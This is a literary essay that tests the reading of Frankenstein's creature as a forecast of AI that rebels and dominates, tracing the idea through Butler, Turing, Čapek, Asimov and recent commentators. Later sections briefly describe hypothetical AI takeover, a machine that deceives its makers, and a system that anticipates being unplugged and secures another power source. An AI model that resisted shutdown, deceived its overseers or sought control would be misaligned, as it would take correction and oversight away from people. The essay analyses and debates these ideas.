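# Frankenstein's Creature as a Model for AI That Rebels and Dominates

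## The novel and the argument drawn from it

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* is an English novel of 1818 about Victor Frankenstein, a student who builds a body from dead matter, gives it life, and abandons the being the night he wakes. Victor later loses nearly everyone he loves because of the being. The subtitle refers to the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods for human beings and, in some versions, made them. Shelley gave the being no name. Victor calls him wretch, fiend, dæmon and monster, critics usually call him the creature, and he has long been popularly known as Frankenstein, his maker's surname.

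People who write about artificial intelligence often treat *Frankenstein* as a forecast. On what may be called the rebellion reading, the novel shows that an artificial mind with humanlike reasoning will reject its inferior status and seek to dominate. Whether the novel supports this reading depends largely on what the characters do to each other and in what order, and the films are a poor guide to those events.

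### The story

Victor grows up in Geneva in a prosperous and affectionate family and leaves at seventeen for the university of Ingolstadt, in Bavaria. He moves from chemistry to anatomy and discovers how to animate lifeless matter, though he refuses to tell anyone the method. He works on the body for nearly two years, collecting materials from charnel houses, a dissecting room and a slaughterhouse. He makes the frame about eight feet tall because small parts slow him down. He already imagines "a new species" that would bless him as its source and owe him more gratitude than any child owes a father.

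The creature opens his eyes one November night. Victor, who had chosen the features for their beauty, finds the living face unbearable and runs from the room. He falls asleep, and wakes to see the creature holding up the bed curtain, making inarticulate sounds and stretching out a hand. He flees again. When he comes back the next day, he finds the creature gone and claps his hands for joy. He then falls ill for several months, and even after he recovers he does not look for the creature.

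The creature has meanwhile wandered into the forest, at first unable to tell his senses apart. He learns to keep a fire going. A shepherd runs from him and villagers drive him out with stones, so he hides in a hovel attached to a cottage and watches the family through a chink in the boards. De Lacey, who is old and blind, lives there with his grown children, Felix and Agatha. The creature secretly cuts their firewood at night. He learns to speak by listening to them, and to read by following the lessons Felix gives Safie, the daughter of a Turkish merchant. Eventually he approaches De Lacey, who cannot see him and answers him kindly. Felix comes in and beats him with a stick. After the family moves out, the creature burns the empty cottage and sets off for Geneva, which he knows of from papers in the clothes he took from Victor's rooms. On the way he saves a girl from drowning in a river,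 and her companion shoots him.

Outside Geneva, the creature meets a small boy and thinks of carrying him off as a companion, believing him too young to have learned prejudice. The boy struggles, calls him a monster and says his father, M. Frankenstein, will punish him. The creature strangles the boy, who is William, Victor's youngest brother. He then takes a miniature portrait William was wearing and plants it on Justine Moritz, a servant whom the Frankensteins treat almost as a daughter. A court condemns her for the murder. Victor has guessed the truth after seeing the creature near the spot in a flash of lightning, but he stays silent because he expects people to think him mad, and Justine is executed.

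About two months later the creature finds Victor on a glacier above Chamonix. Victor tries to kill him, but the creature dodges, asks to be heard, and tells his life story in a hut on the mountain. He then asks Victor to make him a female of his own kind, as ugly as himself. He promises that if Victor does, he and his companion will go to the wilds of South America and no human being will see them again, and Victor agrees.

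Victor puts off making the creature a mate, travels to Britain with his friend Henry Clerval, and sets up a laboratory on one of the Orkney islands. With the second body half finished, he begins to fear what the couple's descendants might do to the human race. He looks up, sees the creature watching at the window, and tears the body to pieces. The creature returns some hours later, declares himself Victor's master, and orders him to obey. Victor refuses, and the creature promises to be with him on his wedding night.

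The creature kills Clerval next. Victor spends months in an Irish prison, suspected of the murder, before a grand jury clears him. He goes home and marries Elizabeth Lavenza, the cousin he grew up with, and the creature kills her that night. Victor's father dies of grief within days.

Victor then hunts the creature north, through Russia and out onto the Arctic ice. The creature leaves marks and messages, and once a dead hare to eat, to keep Victor from giving up. An exploring ship takes Victor aboard, half frozen. He tells the captain his story and dies, and the captain finds the creature standing over the corpse. In his last speech the creature counts Victor among his victims and says his crimes disgusted him while he committed them. He also asks why he should be thought the only criminal when all humankind had sinned against him. He says he will burn himself on a pyre in the far north,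 then jumps onto a raft of ice and drifts out of sight, and the novel ends without showing his death.

### Three narrators, one inside another

The captain, Robert Walton, writes the whole book as letters and a journal for his sister in England. His papers contain Victor's life story, which in turn contains the creature's. Deidre Lynch, who teaches the novel at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette in *Our ‘Frankenstein’ fixation* that this structure makes it a surprise when the creature first speaks for himself. By then the reader has had a whole volume of Victor's loathing for the creature, who turns out to be eloquent and perhaps more human than his maker. Stage versions from 1823 onward cut most of his speech.

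The same design means that the creature's words reach the reader only through Victor and Walton. The creature talks to Victor in the hut, and years later Victor, who is dying, repeats the speech to Walton in the first person, over several chapters. Walton writes it up at night, "as nearly as possible in his own words", or takes notes when the ship keeps him busy. Victor then asks to see the manuscript and revises it. Romantic Circles, a scholarly site on the literature of the period, emphasizes that Walton mentions only near the end that Victor "corrected and augmented" the record, which leaves open what Victor may have added or left out. Walton adds that Victor mostly revised the conversations with his enemy, on which any account of the creature's aims has to rest.

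Victor is not a neutral witness. He wants Walton to kill the creature if he dies before he can do it himself, and he warns Walton that the creature is persuasive. On Orkney he sees malice and treachery in the creature's face at the window. Romantic Circles calls this reading baseless, since Victor has neither seen nor spoken to the creature for a year. A reader might therefore discount the creature's threats a little, because they support Victor's case, and give more weight to his pleas and arguments, which Victor reported even though they damage it. Walton can confirm some of the story. He sees a gigantic figure on a sledge before he meets Victor, handles copies of Safie's letters that the creature had made as proof, and hears the creature's final speech himself. But Walton has come to love Victor as a brother, so he is not a neutral witness to that speech either.

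### The texts of 1818 and 1831

Shelley began the story at eighteen, in the wet summer of 1816, when Lord Byron proposed to a small party on Lake Geneva that each of them write a ghost story. The first edition, the 1818 text, was published anonymously on New Year's Day in three volumes and five hundred copies. It was dedicated to her father, the radical philosopher William Godwin, and had an epigraph from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks God whether he had ever requested to be made. Her husband, the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley, wrote 4,000 to 5,000 of the novel's 72,000 words, according to the editor Charles Robinson, whose figures Jeremy Kessler quotes in The New Atlantis' *Creating Frankenstein* (2009).

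Godwin arranged a reprint in 1823, and Robinson (1996), in *Introduction to The Frankenstein Notebooks*, attributes at least 120 altered words in it to him. Shelley then revised the book herself for a one-volume edition in 1831. This edition has her name on the title page, 24 numbered chapters in place of the three volumes, no Milton epigraph, and a new introduction. It was the standard version for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so most readers have encountered the creature through that introduction.

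In the introduction to the novel, reprinted by Toronto Metropolitan University as *Author's Introduction*, Shelley answers people who kept asking how a young girl came to think of so hideous an idea. She describes listening to Byron and her husband talk about galvanism, the use of electricity to make dead muscle move, and then lying awake while her imagination, "unbidden", showed her a student kneeling beside the thing he had put together. She explains that the vision is frightful because it shows a human attempt to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world". The student runs away, hopes that the spark of life will go out if he leaves the thing alone, and wakes to find yellow eyes looking at him. Her account of the vision ends there and leaves out the creature's education, his grievances and his request for a companion, so a reader who starts with the introduction will expect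 a book about a maker's presumption and terror. Pamela Clemit, in *Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay*, thinks the introduction later recast the novel as the product of private, involuntary experience, and that the political and philosophical writing of Godwin's circle is a better guide to what Shelley was doing in 1818.

Shelley also claimed in 1831 that she had revised only the style, mostly near the beginning, and had changed no part of the story. Most scholars don't accept this, but they disagree about how the story changed. Students and staff at Marymount University, annotating Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, find that the 1818 Victor brings disaster on himself through pride, while the 1831 Victor is at the mercy of fate. Kessler finds that the 1831 text puts more stress on the maker's pride and less on the creature's potential goodness. Walton's opening letters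 give some support to both views. In Shelley's revised *Frankenstein; or, the modern prometheus*, Walton now boasts that nothing can stop the "resolved will of man", but he also confesses that something he does not understand is at work in his soul. Neither addition concerns the creature, whose speeches are quoted below from the 1818 text.

### The rebellion reading as an argument

Nobody in the novel puts forward the rebellion reading, and people who invoke it seldom spell it out. Written as premises, it comes to this:

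1. The made mind reasons like a human.
2. It is held in an inferior position.
3. A mind of that kind will fight to leave that position.
4. Once free, it will seek to dominate humans and other species.
5. AI will be such a mind.

If all five hold, AI will rebel and then try to rule.

The first premise has a clear basis in the novel. When the creature hears history read aloud in the cottage, he "could not conceive how one man could go forth to murder his fellow", and he wonders why there are laws and governments at all. He is a person thinking about politics, somewhat as a child of Godwin's household might.

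The premise about inferiority comes from the same lessons. The creature learns that society respects rank and riches, and that it treats a man with neither, except in very rare instances, as "a vagabond and a slave" who must waste his powers for the profit of a few. He then asks what he is, since he has no money, friends or property, and his body frightens people.

Readers who see the creature as fighting to break free can point to the scene on the glacier. The creature tells Victor to do his duty by him, sets conditions, and threatens to "glut the maw of death" if Victor refuses. He also reminds Victor that Victor made him the stronger of the two.

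The fourth premise relies on the end of that conversation, where the creature says he may become "the scourge of your fellow-creatures". He tells Victor to choose between this and letting him leave the neighbourhood of man for good and live harmlessly. The premise also covers species as well as individuals, and to support that part its defenders have to cite Victor's fear, on Orkney, of the children the creature might have.

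Nothing in the novel supplies premise 5, which links the creature to AI. The creature is flesh, and the 1818 preface, which Shelley remembered as her husband's work, presents the creature's making as impossible but useful for depicting human passions. Support for the premise has to come from outside the book, and it must show that AI resembles the creature both in how it reasons and in how people treat it. The novel also gives limited support to premises 3 and 4, because they are general claims about minds and it offers only one invented case. A novel can make such claims vivid, or show how they might come true, but it can't show how often they do.

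The word "rebellion" also covers at least four different things, and the novel has a clear example of each.

Disobedience is refusing to do what someone in authority orders. On the glacier, Victor shouts at the creature to leave and spare him the sight of his "detested form". The creature disobeys his maker by staying, and he puts his hands over Victor's eyes, but he hurts no one.

The creature murders Elizabeth in revenge. Her death doesn't bring him a companion, safety or freedom. He wants Victor to feel what he himself felt when Victor destroyed the female creature meant to be his companion.

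Liberation means escaping another's power. Safie's mother, a Christian Arab whom the Turks had enslaved, taught her daughter to want independence of mind. When Safie's father tries to take her back to Constantinople, where she fears she will live in a harem, she runs away and crosses Europe to join Felix. She wants to live in a country that gives women some standing, not to rule anyone there.

Domination means ruling or disposing of others for one's own ends. Humans are responsible for the clearest example in the novel. When Felix reads aloud about the European discovery of America, the creature and Safie weep together over what happened to the people who already lived there. Those people had never enslaved the conquerors or done them any wrong to avenge.

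Safie frees herself without going on to dominate anyone, and the conquerors had nothing to free themselves from before they dominated others. A reader who grants premise 3, which concerns liberation, therefore has no reason yet to grant premise 4. The murders don't provide one either if the creature's motive is revenge. The hardest scene to classify is the one on Orkney, where the creature calls himself Victor's master and tells him to obey. He is certainly claiming power over Victor, but he wants Victor to finish the companion with whom he has promised to go away.

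## How the creature came to stand for a rebellious machine

Victor builds his creature out of flesh, gives him no work to do, and makes only one of him. The rebellious machine that people now call a Frankenstein is made of metal or software, starts out with a job humans gave it, and is usually one of many. Playwrights, film-makers and science-fiction writers made these changes over a little more than a century, and some of the most influential writers were not adapting Shelley.

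### On stage and screen

Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, the Fate of Frankenstein*, the first stage adaptation of the novel, opened at the English Opera House in London on 28 July 1823 and ran for 37 performances that season. The creature never speaks in the play, and Thomas Potter Cooke performed him in mime, with light blue skin. In one scene he tries to catch musical notes with his hands, and in another he shows that he relishes kidnapping William. The playbill gave a row of dashes in place of the character's name, as the historian Jill Lepore describes in The New Yorker's *The Strange and Twisted Life of “Frankenstein”* (2018). Shelley saw the play and liked the dashes and Cooke's acting better than the adaptation as a whole.

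Without his speeches, the creature loses most of his case against Victor. In the novel he tells Victor what a maker owes, recounts his own education, and offers to leave him in peace and go to South America if Victor makes him a companion. An actor can mime loneliness or rage, but can hardly mime these arguments. Peake replaced them with a moral, which he announced in his title, *Presumption*. Frankenstein presumes to create life, and an avalanche buries him and the creature together. A reviewer for the Theatrical Observer understood the moral and wrote of a man "trespassing on the work of the universal creator".

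The Times, however, complained that the creature's gentle moments blurred his function as the agent of an impious man's downfall. The Examiner's critic disliked hearing the pursuit of attainable knowledge called impious, and half suspected a satire on British policy in Ireland, which in his view created monsters and then shot them for being what it had made them. A sympathetic viewer could therefore see even a silent creature as someone others had wronged, but the following year the foreign secretary, George Canning, used him in the opposite way in a parliamentary debate on slavery.

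Peake's success prompted Godwin's 1823 reprint of the novel and led to many imitations. Romantic Circles' *Plays of Frankenstein* draws on a catalogue of ninety-six dramatic versions by the scholar Steven Earl Forry, who says the early ones spread many popular misconceptions about the book. Universal Pictures noticed Peggy Webling's 1927 drawing-room melodrama when it was revived in 1930, and the play became the basis of James Whale's 1931 film. Some elements of Peake's play survived in the film. Peake had written the line "It lives!" and invented a comic servant called Fritz, whom Broadway Play Publishing's *Richard Brinsley Peake* identifies as the forerunner of Igor, the laboratory assistant in later films.

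In Whale's film, Fritz is sent to fetch a brain, but he drops the healthy one and takes a criminal's instead. Boris Karloff's creature, who grunts but barely speaks, then kills several people before villagers trap him in a burning windmill. According to notes on technophobia from Aberystwyth University, the novel has no demented assistant, no criminal brain, no random rampage and no reassuring extermination at the end.

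The brain matters most for the rebellion reading because it changes the explanation of the violence. Shelley's creature begins harmless and turns violent after people attack and reject him. Whale gives his creature a defective brain, though he keeps some of the older explanation by having Fritz torment the creature with a torch. A defective brain makes for a simple warning to engineers, but it is poor evidence that a humanlike mind will fight to leave an inferior position, because a creature that kills due to a brain defect might have been docile with a sound brain.

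### Butler, Turing and the machines that take over

The idea that machines might replace humans as the ruling species has a separate origin. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler wrote a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler was an English sheep farmer there who later became a well-known satirist. *Darwin Among the Machines* treats machinery as a new kingdom of life beside the vegetable and the animal. Butler suggests that human use shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. Small watches, for example, may one day replace clocks entirely, leaving clocks as extinct as the ancient saurians. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects this power to serve machines as intellect has served humans. He concludes that humans will,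 over the ages, become the inferior race.

Butler's machines gain supremacy through human dependence on them rather than by rebelling, as more people every day spend their lives tending machines. He imagines the machines free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, and expects them to treat humans about as well as humans treat horses and dogs, since they will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Butler ends by calling for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if this is now impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant this, and he gave the same ideas a satirical setting in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has destroyed all the machinery of the previous three centuries.

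Butler needs only one part of the five premises above, the claim in the fourth that machines end up dominant. His argument doesn't require a subordinate mind that resents its position and fights to leave it.

Alan Turing, the mathematician whose work underlies much of computer science, took his picture of the future from Butler. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, he supposed that machines would soon outstrip people once they could think at all. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited *Erewhon* for this idea and did not name *Frankenstein*.

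Turing's critics were more willing to invoke Frankenstein. The English press did so in November 1946, when word spread of plans for an "electronic brain". In 1952, Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher who rejected Turing's views, wrote of the "Frankenstein nature of the machine-mind". Turing had addressed this type of objection in a 1948 report, where he listed the religious belief that building an intelligent machine would be "Promethean irreverence" and dismissed it as purely emotional.

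Turing may not have been wholly serious about the takeover either. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats his remarks as partly a joke at the expense of people who feared it. It also traces the word "superseded" from *Erewhon*, through Turing's broadcasts, to a warning about AI that the physicist Stephen Hawking gave the BBC in December 2014. That warning therefore has a history that does not involve Shelley.

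### Čapek's workers

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for Rossum's Universal Robots, gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. His robots are closer in material to Shelley's creature than to steel machines. Ploughshares' *The Evolution of Artificial Life in Science Fiction* quotes a visitor's tour of the factory, which has vats for brains, a mill for spinning nerves and veins, and a trough that mixes the paste for a thousand robots at a time. Victor wants to create a grateful new species and stops at one being, whereas Rossum's company makes robots in bulk to sell as cheap workers.

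The motive for revolt also changes. Radius, who leads the robots, despises humans because they are weaker and less skilful than robots and do nothing except give orders. "I don't want a master," he says. "I want to be master." He moves from wanting freedom to wanting domination, a step that Shelley's creature never quite takes, even when he calls himself Victor's master on Orkney. Meanwhile, humans have stopped having children, and statesmen have used robots in war. The robots destroy what is left of humanity and take over the world. The play thus combines all four premises about a made mind, that it reasons, serves, revolts and rules.

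Ploughshares presents this as an extension of the revenge plot in *Frankenstein*, but it changes the order of the novel's events to make the two match. It says the creature turns vengeful only after Victor breaks his promise to make him a mate, and it quotes a threat the creature makes on the glacier as proof. In the novel, the creature makes that threat before Victor has promised him anything, and after killing William.

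The golem of Jewish legend may be a better ancestor for the rebellious servant. In *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) propose naming the pattern after the golem instead of Frankenstein. In the best-known version of the legend, set in the late sixteenth century, Rabbi Löw of Prague makes a man of clay to protect the Jews of the ghetto. The rabbi must deactivate the golem every Sabbath, and when he forgets once, the golem runs wild. Nobody has wronged this golem, who does his work well until his maker's control lapses. Shelley's creature, as Barthelmess and Furbach point out, does harm because no one will accept him as a social and emotional being. People tend to conflate these stories, and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics mentions Shelley's monster, the golem and Čapek's robot in a single sentence.

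*The Artificial Alien* (Klass, 1983) traces how robots in fiction changed from threatening beings of flesh and blood to mechanical ones. By the 1920s, when the first science fiction magazines appeared, the stock robot was a metal thing without feelings. It still killed its maker, but no longer for any reason a reader might share.

### Asimov and the Frankenstein complex

Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist who became one of the most widely read science-fiction writers, started reading these magazines in the 1930s and soon tired of the plot. Eando Binder, a pen name for two brothers, also departed from it in "I, Robot", which Amazing Stories printed in January 1939. The story is about a decent robot called Adam Link whom people fear and mistreat. The roboticist Robin Murphy retells one episode in Robotics Through Science Fiction's *The original “I, Robot” Had A Frankenstein Complex* (2022).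 After the police have killed his dog and jailed him, Adam finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and realizes why everyone has been so cruel. In Binder's story, the expectation that a machine will rebel is a prejudice people hold against it before it has done anything. Murphy thinks Asimov coined the phrase "Frankenstein complex" in response. Asimov's publisher later used Binder's title for Asimov's first collection of robot stories, against Asimov's wishes.

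Asimov's answer was the Three Laws of Robotics, ranked rules built into every robot's brain, which he first set out in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

The phrase "Frankenstein complex" appeared five years later in "Little Lost Robot", which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* dates to the March 1947 issue of Astounding. In the version in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), researchers at a space base have a few robots with a weakened First Law, because ordinary robots kept rushing to rescue people from radiation that humans could stand for a while but robots could not. The modified robots still may not injure anyone, but they may let someone come to harm. A physicist swears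 at one and tells it to go lose itself, and it hides among sixty-two normal robots that look exactly like it.

Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's psychologist for robots, is horrified to learn of the modification. She tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that all normal life "resents domination", and resents it more when the one in charge is inferior. She argues that robots are physically, and to some extent mentally, superior to people. Only the First Law keeps them "slavish", and without it the first order anyone gave a robot would end in that person's death. Bogert, amused, calls this a "Frankenstein Complex", but admits it has a certain justification, which is why the robots have a First Law.

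Calvin states premise 3, that a mind held in an inferior position will fight to leave it, as a general law of life. Asimov gave the speech to the character who understands robots best, and then let events support her. The missing robot lies to her, fakes its reactions in her tests, and tries to attack her when she exposes it, but what remains of the First Law holds it back.

By 1964 Asimov was describing the complex as a delusion. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, he summarized *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* and complained that under their influence writers knew only one story, in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator". His own robots, he wrote, were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He compared them to everyday objects with built-in safeguards, such as knives with hilts, stairs with banisters and pressure cookers with safety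 valves. He argued that engineers would design a robot's thought processes just as they design the rest of it, with safeguards as complete as people could make them, though perhaps not perfect.

The argument assumes that robots will serve. On this view, even robots that think like people would not necessarily resent serving, because a made mind wants what its makers put into it, and they have no reason to put in a hatred of orders. That is a good reply to premise 3 if engineers can shape a mind's motives about as reliably as they shape a hilt. "Little Lost Robot" shows how much can go wrong when engineers delete half of a robot's First Law.

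In the same essay, Asimov accurately reports that the creature finds no place in human society and turns on Victor out of misery, but he then oddly explains the novel as a version of Faust. Since only God can make a soul, he argues, Frankenstein could at best make a soulless intelligence, and he deserved to suffer for trying. This is close to the moral of Peake's play, and it leaves out everything the creature says in his own defence. In 1981, in a passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, Asimov wrote that the single basic plot of stories about intelligent machines is that the machine "is created to serve man, but that it ends by dominating man". That description fits *R.U.R.* exactly but not *Frankenstein*, where Victor never gives the creature a task and the creature offers to go away. Asimov's phrase "Frankenstein complex" in effect named Čapek's plot after Shelley's novel, and it is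 now so established that researchers have built a questionnaire to measure the fear.

Critics have found two main faults with Asimov's account. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls his claim to have broken the mould "a trifle disingenuous", since Binder and several others had already written about sympathetic robots. Gorman Beauchamp argued in 1980 that Asimov's stories keep alive the fear he said he was fighting, and Calvin's speech is strong evidence for Beauchamp's argument. Barthelmess and Furbach similarly argue that the Three Laws imply that robots are dangerous unless something restrains them. They observe that nobody has demanded the Three Laws for cars that brake automatically, although such cars protect people too.

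Asimov could fairly reply that a safety valve also implies a danger, and that this doesn't make cooks hysterical. But a valve holds back steam, which has no intentions, while the First Law, as Calvin understands it, holds back a being that would otherwise kill the person giving it orders. The laws fit with Asimov's essay as long as they are one part of a mind designed to be harmless. If they instead restrain a mind that hates its place, as Calvin believes, Asimov has conceded most of the rebellion reading and is arguing only about how strong the restraint is.

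### Whether the novel was about AI from the start

In her essay for the bicentenary, Lepore writes that the reading of *Frankenstein* as a cautionary tale for Silicon Valley "derives less from the 1818 novel" than from later stage and film versions, above all the 1931 film, and took its modern form after Hiroshima. She cites an MIT Press edition annotated for scientists and engineers, in which one note likens Victor's remorse to that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Lepore accepts that people can use the book this way, but thinks it means stripping out nearly everything about sex, birth and women. Shelley had lost her first baby in 1815, and wrote in her diary that she dreamed it had only been cold and revived when they rubbed it before the fire.

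The early reviews support Lepore. According to Prospect's *Frankenstein, a tale of scientific hubris?* (2018), they treated the novel as a peculiar and sometimes repulsive romance, and apparently no one in the nineteenth century took it to have a message for the ethics of science. That claim is too strong if it includes the play, which the Theatrical Observer took as a warning about exceeding human limits on first seeing it. But this exception strengthens Lepore's point about where the warning came from. Shelley's 1831 introduction is harder for Lepore to explain. In it, eight years after seeing Peake's play, Shelley expressed horror at mocking the Creator's mechanism, which is something like Peake's moral.

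Lepore's dates are less certain. Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at Notre Dame and the author of *Artificial Life After Frankenstein*, said in WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* that Shelley's biographer Miranda Seymour had found newspapers from the late 1820s and 1830s comparing Charles Babbage's calculating machines to Frankenstein's creation. If so, people had connected the story with thinking machines a century before Karloff and Hiroshima. But the play was already a hit by then, so the comparison could have come from either the book or the stage.

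Some writers hold that no such history is necessary because the novel was already about AI in 1818. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) claims that it "has always, literally, been about artificial intelligence", and calls the creature "a product of machine learning" because he learned everything he knows from humans. The novel is about an intelligence that somebody made, but "machine learning" is closer to a pun, since the creature learns with a living body, from hunger, cold, and people he watches through a crack in a wall. The essay then pairs him with Čapek's enslaved robots and says that both destroy their creators, which introduces premises 2 and 3.

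David Lloyd Dusenbury makes a more interesting case in *Postnatural Intelligence*, published in First Things, where he calls the novel "the genesis-book of artificial intelligence". He connects it with *Machine Man* (1747), in which the French materialist Julien de La Mettrie called for a new Prometheus to build a talking machine. Dusenbury offers no evidence that Shelley had read La Mettrie, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He finds the creature dangerous because it is eloquent. A made being that can plead can also lie, and Victor warns Walton that the creature does. It is also faster and more cunning than its maker. Dusenbury's argument therefore relies on premise 1, humanlike reasoning, and premise 5, that AI will be a mind of this kind, but the danger he describes is deception rather than revolt.

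Lepore's history can't explain this version, because it depends on the creature's eloquence, which stage and film adaptations removed. Dusenbury took this version from the novel, but his evidence is weaker than he suggests. The warnings about treachery come from Victor, who wants the creature dead and who destroyed the companion before anyone could find out whether the creature would keep his word. The creature does frame Justine, though, so he is capable of deceit.

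Lepore and her opponents are mostly arguing about different things. The 1818 text has a made mind that learns, reasons and outmatches its maker. Lepore is right that Peake and Whale did much to shape the lesson for technologists. But she credits the film with too much beyond that, because its mute creature with a criminal's brain differs greatly from an intelligent machine that refuses to serve. That figure comes more from Čapek, while the succession of species comes from Butler and the name from Asimov.

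### Del Toro's film and its commentators

Guillermo del Toro's film of the novel had a limited cinema release in October 2025 and reached Netflix in November. He restored the creature's speech and gave Victor a violent father, whose cruelty Victor passes on. He also invented a war profiteer who pays for the experiments because he hopes to live forever. In an interview that WBUR replayed on Halloween, del Toro said that his concern was "not artificial intelligence, but natural stupidity". He wanted Victor to have the arrogance of the "tech bros", who create without considering the consequences. Del Toro relies on none of the five premises. He compares Victor with the people who run technology companies, and that comparison would hold even if AI never had a wish of its own.

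Hunt, on the same programme, drew two arguments from the novel that need different premises. In one, she starts with Victor on Orkney, imagining that the creature and his companion will found a species that wipes out humanity. She sees this as the thought experiment about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar. The argument relies on premise 4, domination, and premise 5, and it works whether or not anyone has oppressed the new species. Hunt also calls the creature himself a superintelligence, which is a stretch, because he learns fast and is immensely strong but reasons like a gifted human being. She calls Victor's destruction of the companion tyrannical and murderous, so she doesn't think his fear justified it.

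In her other argument, Hunt reads the novel as a study of child abuse, in which neglect makes the creature's behaviour monstrous, and she thinks people would owe intelligent machines the kind of care they owe children. She cites Turing's 1948 proposal to train a machine as one raises a child. This argument relies on premises 1 and 5 but replaces premise 3 with the conditional claim that a made mind may turn on people if they mistreat it. It is incompatible with the full rebellion reading, because on Hunt's account good treatment could prevent the revolt.

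The philosopher Christopher DiCarlo, asked whether AI is a modern Frankenstein's monster, answered "Perhaps". He expects companies to build systems that think like humans, only far better, and fears that they will then let those systems improve themselves until nobody knows "what it's going to think of us". DiCarlo uses premises 1 and 5 and treats premise 4 as a possibility. His reasoning does not involve an inferior position. In a recorded comment, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson worried that machines that copy people, instead of helping them do new things, weaken workers and concentrate wealth and power. His argument assumes that AI can match human work, which is a small part of premise 1, and in his account it is the machines' owners who dominate.

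People were reading Butler's 1863 letter again before the film appeared. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* relays a report that the letter had spread on social media after Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew attention to it. The machines that take over in the letter have no grievance against anyone.

Near the end of the WBUR discussion, the host, Meghna Chakrabarti, tried to connect the two kinds of story. She suggested that AI would slip out of control by doing things people couldn't imagine, just as Victor had never imagined that the creature would ask to be cared for and loved. DiCarlo agreed and described a system that anticipates being unplugged and has already found another source of power. But Victor grew up with a great deal of love and can easily imagine it. He withholds it from a creature who tells him plainly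 what he wants, whereas DiCarlo's machine has asked its makers for nothing.

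## How the creature learns and why he turns violent

The creature is less than two years old when he tells Victor on the glacier what he wants. He began knowing nothing, and much of the story he tells in the hut is about how he learned to think. That story is the main evidence for premise 1, that the made mind reasons like a human. It is also relevant to premise 3, that such a mind will fight to leave an inferior position, because the creature blames his violence on what happened to him in the months he describes.

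### From sensation to speech

The creature's earliest memory is of seeing, feeling, hearing and smelling all at once, and he takes a long time to learn to tell these senses apart. In the forest near Ingolstadt he feels pain on every side, understands none of it, and sits down and cries. The moon is the first thing he can pick out clearly. Within a few weeks he can tell an insect from a plant, and a sparrow's harsh notes from a blackbird's song. He tries to copy the birds, but the noise he makes frightens him into silence.

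Then he finds a fire that some beggars have left burning. He enjoys the warmth, puts his hand into the embers and snatches it out, puzzled that "the same cause should produce such opposite effects". He notices that wet wood dries and catches fire near the heat, so he dries a supply. When a breeze revives the flames, he makes a fan out of branches. He tries cooking, and learns that heat spoils berries but improves nuts and roots. When food runs short he has to leave the fire behind, and after several hours of hard thought he still can't work out how to make another.

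The philosopher John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that the mind begins like blank paper and gets all its ideas from experience, through the senses and reflection on its own workings. The creature's progress follows Locke closely. Even his burnt hand has a parallel in the *Essay*, where Locke notes that a fire that warms us at one distance hurts us at another. Shelley was reading the book while she wrote the novel. In *Victor Frankenstein's bad habits*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Patricia Fara calls her a firm believer in Locke's ideas about education and describes the creature's mind as a blank slate.

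Shelley's other main debt is to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who, like Victor, came from Geneva. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), the first humans live alone, eat what the forest offers, drink from the nearest stream, and feel pity before they can reason. They become miserable when they live together and start to compare themselves with each other. The creature goes through all this in about a year. He begins beside a brook, eating berries. Before he realizes that the De Laceys' sounds are a language, he stops stealing their food because he sees that it leaves them hungry. Comparison then makes him miserable. After weeks of admiring the family's looks, he sees his own face in a pool and at first can't believe it is his.

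Rousseau also warned, in *Émile* (1762), that a person left to himself among other people from birth would turn out the most disfigured of all, which could summarize the novel. But Shelley departs from Rousseau, whose natural man is content alone, by making the creature want company almost as soon as he sees any. On his first day at the chink in the wall, he watches old De Lacey smile at Agatha, who has been crying, and feels a mixture of pain and pleasure unlike anything he had felt from hunger, cold, warmth or food. He has to turn away, and that night he lies awake, longing to join them.

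He spends the winter working out the family's language. Most of their words don't refer to anything he can see, so he starts with "fire", "milk", "bread" and "wood". He learns that the young man is called "Felix", "brother" or "son", while the old man is only called "father". He can pick out "good", "dearest" and "unhappy" but doesn't know how to use them. He learns faster once Safie arrives, speaking no French, and Felix begins to teach her. Two months later the creature understands most of what the family says, and he boasts that he is well ahead of her. He hurries because he hopes that good French will make them overlook his appearance.

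The literary scholar Michael Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, counts this speed as superhuman and, like Eileen Hunt, calls the creature a superintelligence. But the creature guesses, tests, gets things wrong and asks himself why, as a bright child would. Falk himself notices a gap in the creature's cunning. The creature has Victor's laboratory journal but never thinks of using it to make a companion himself. The novel supports Premise 1, and does so more strongly if "like a human" is taken literally.

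### His books, and the parts of Adam and Satan

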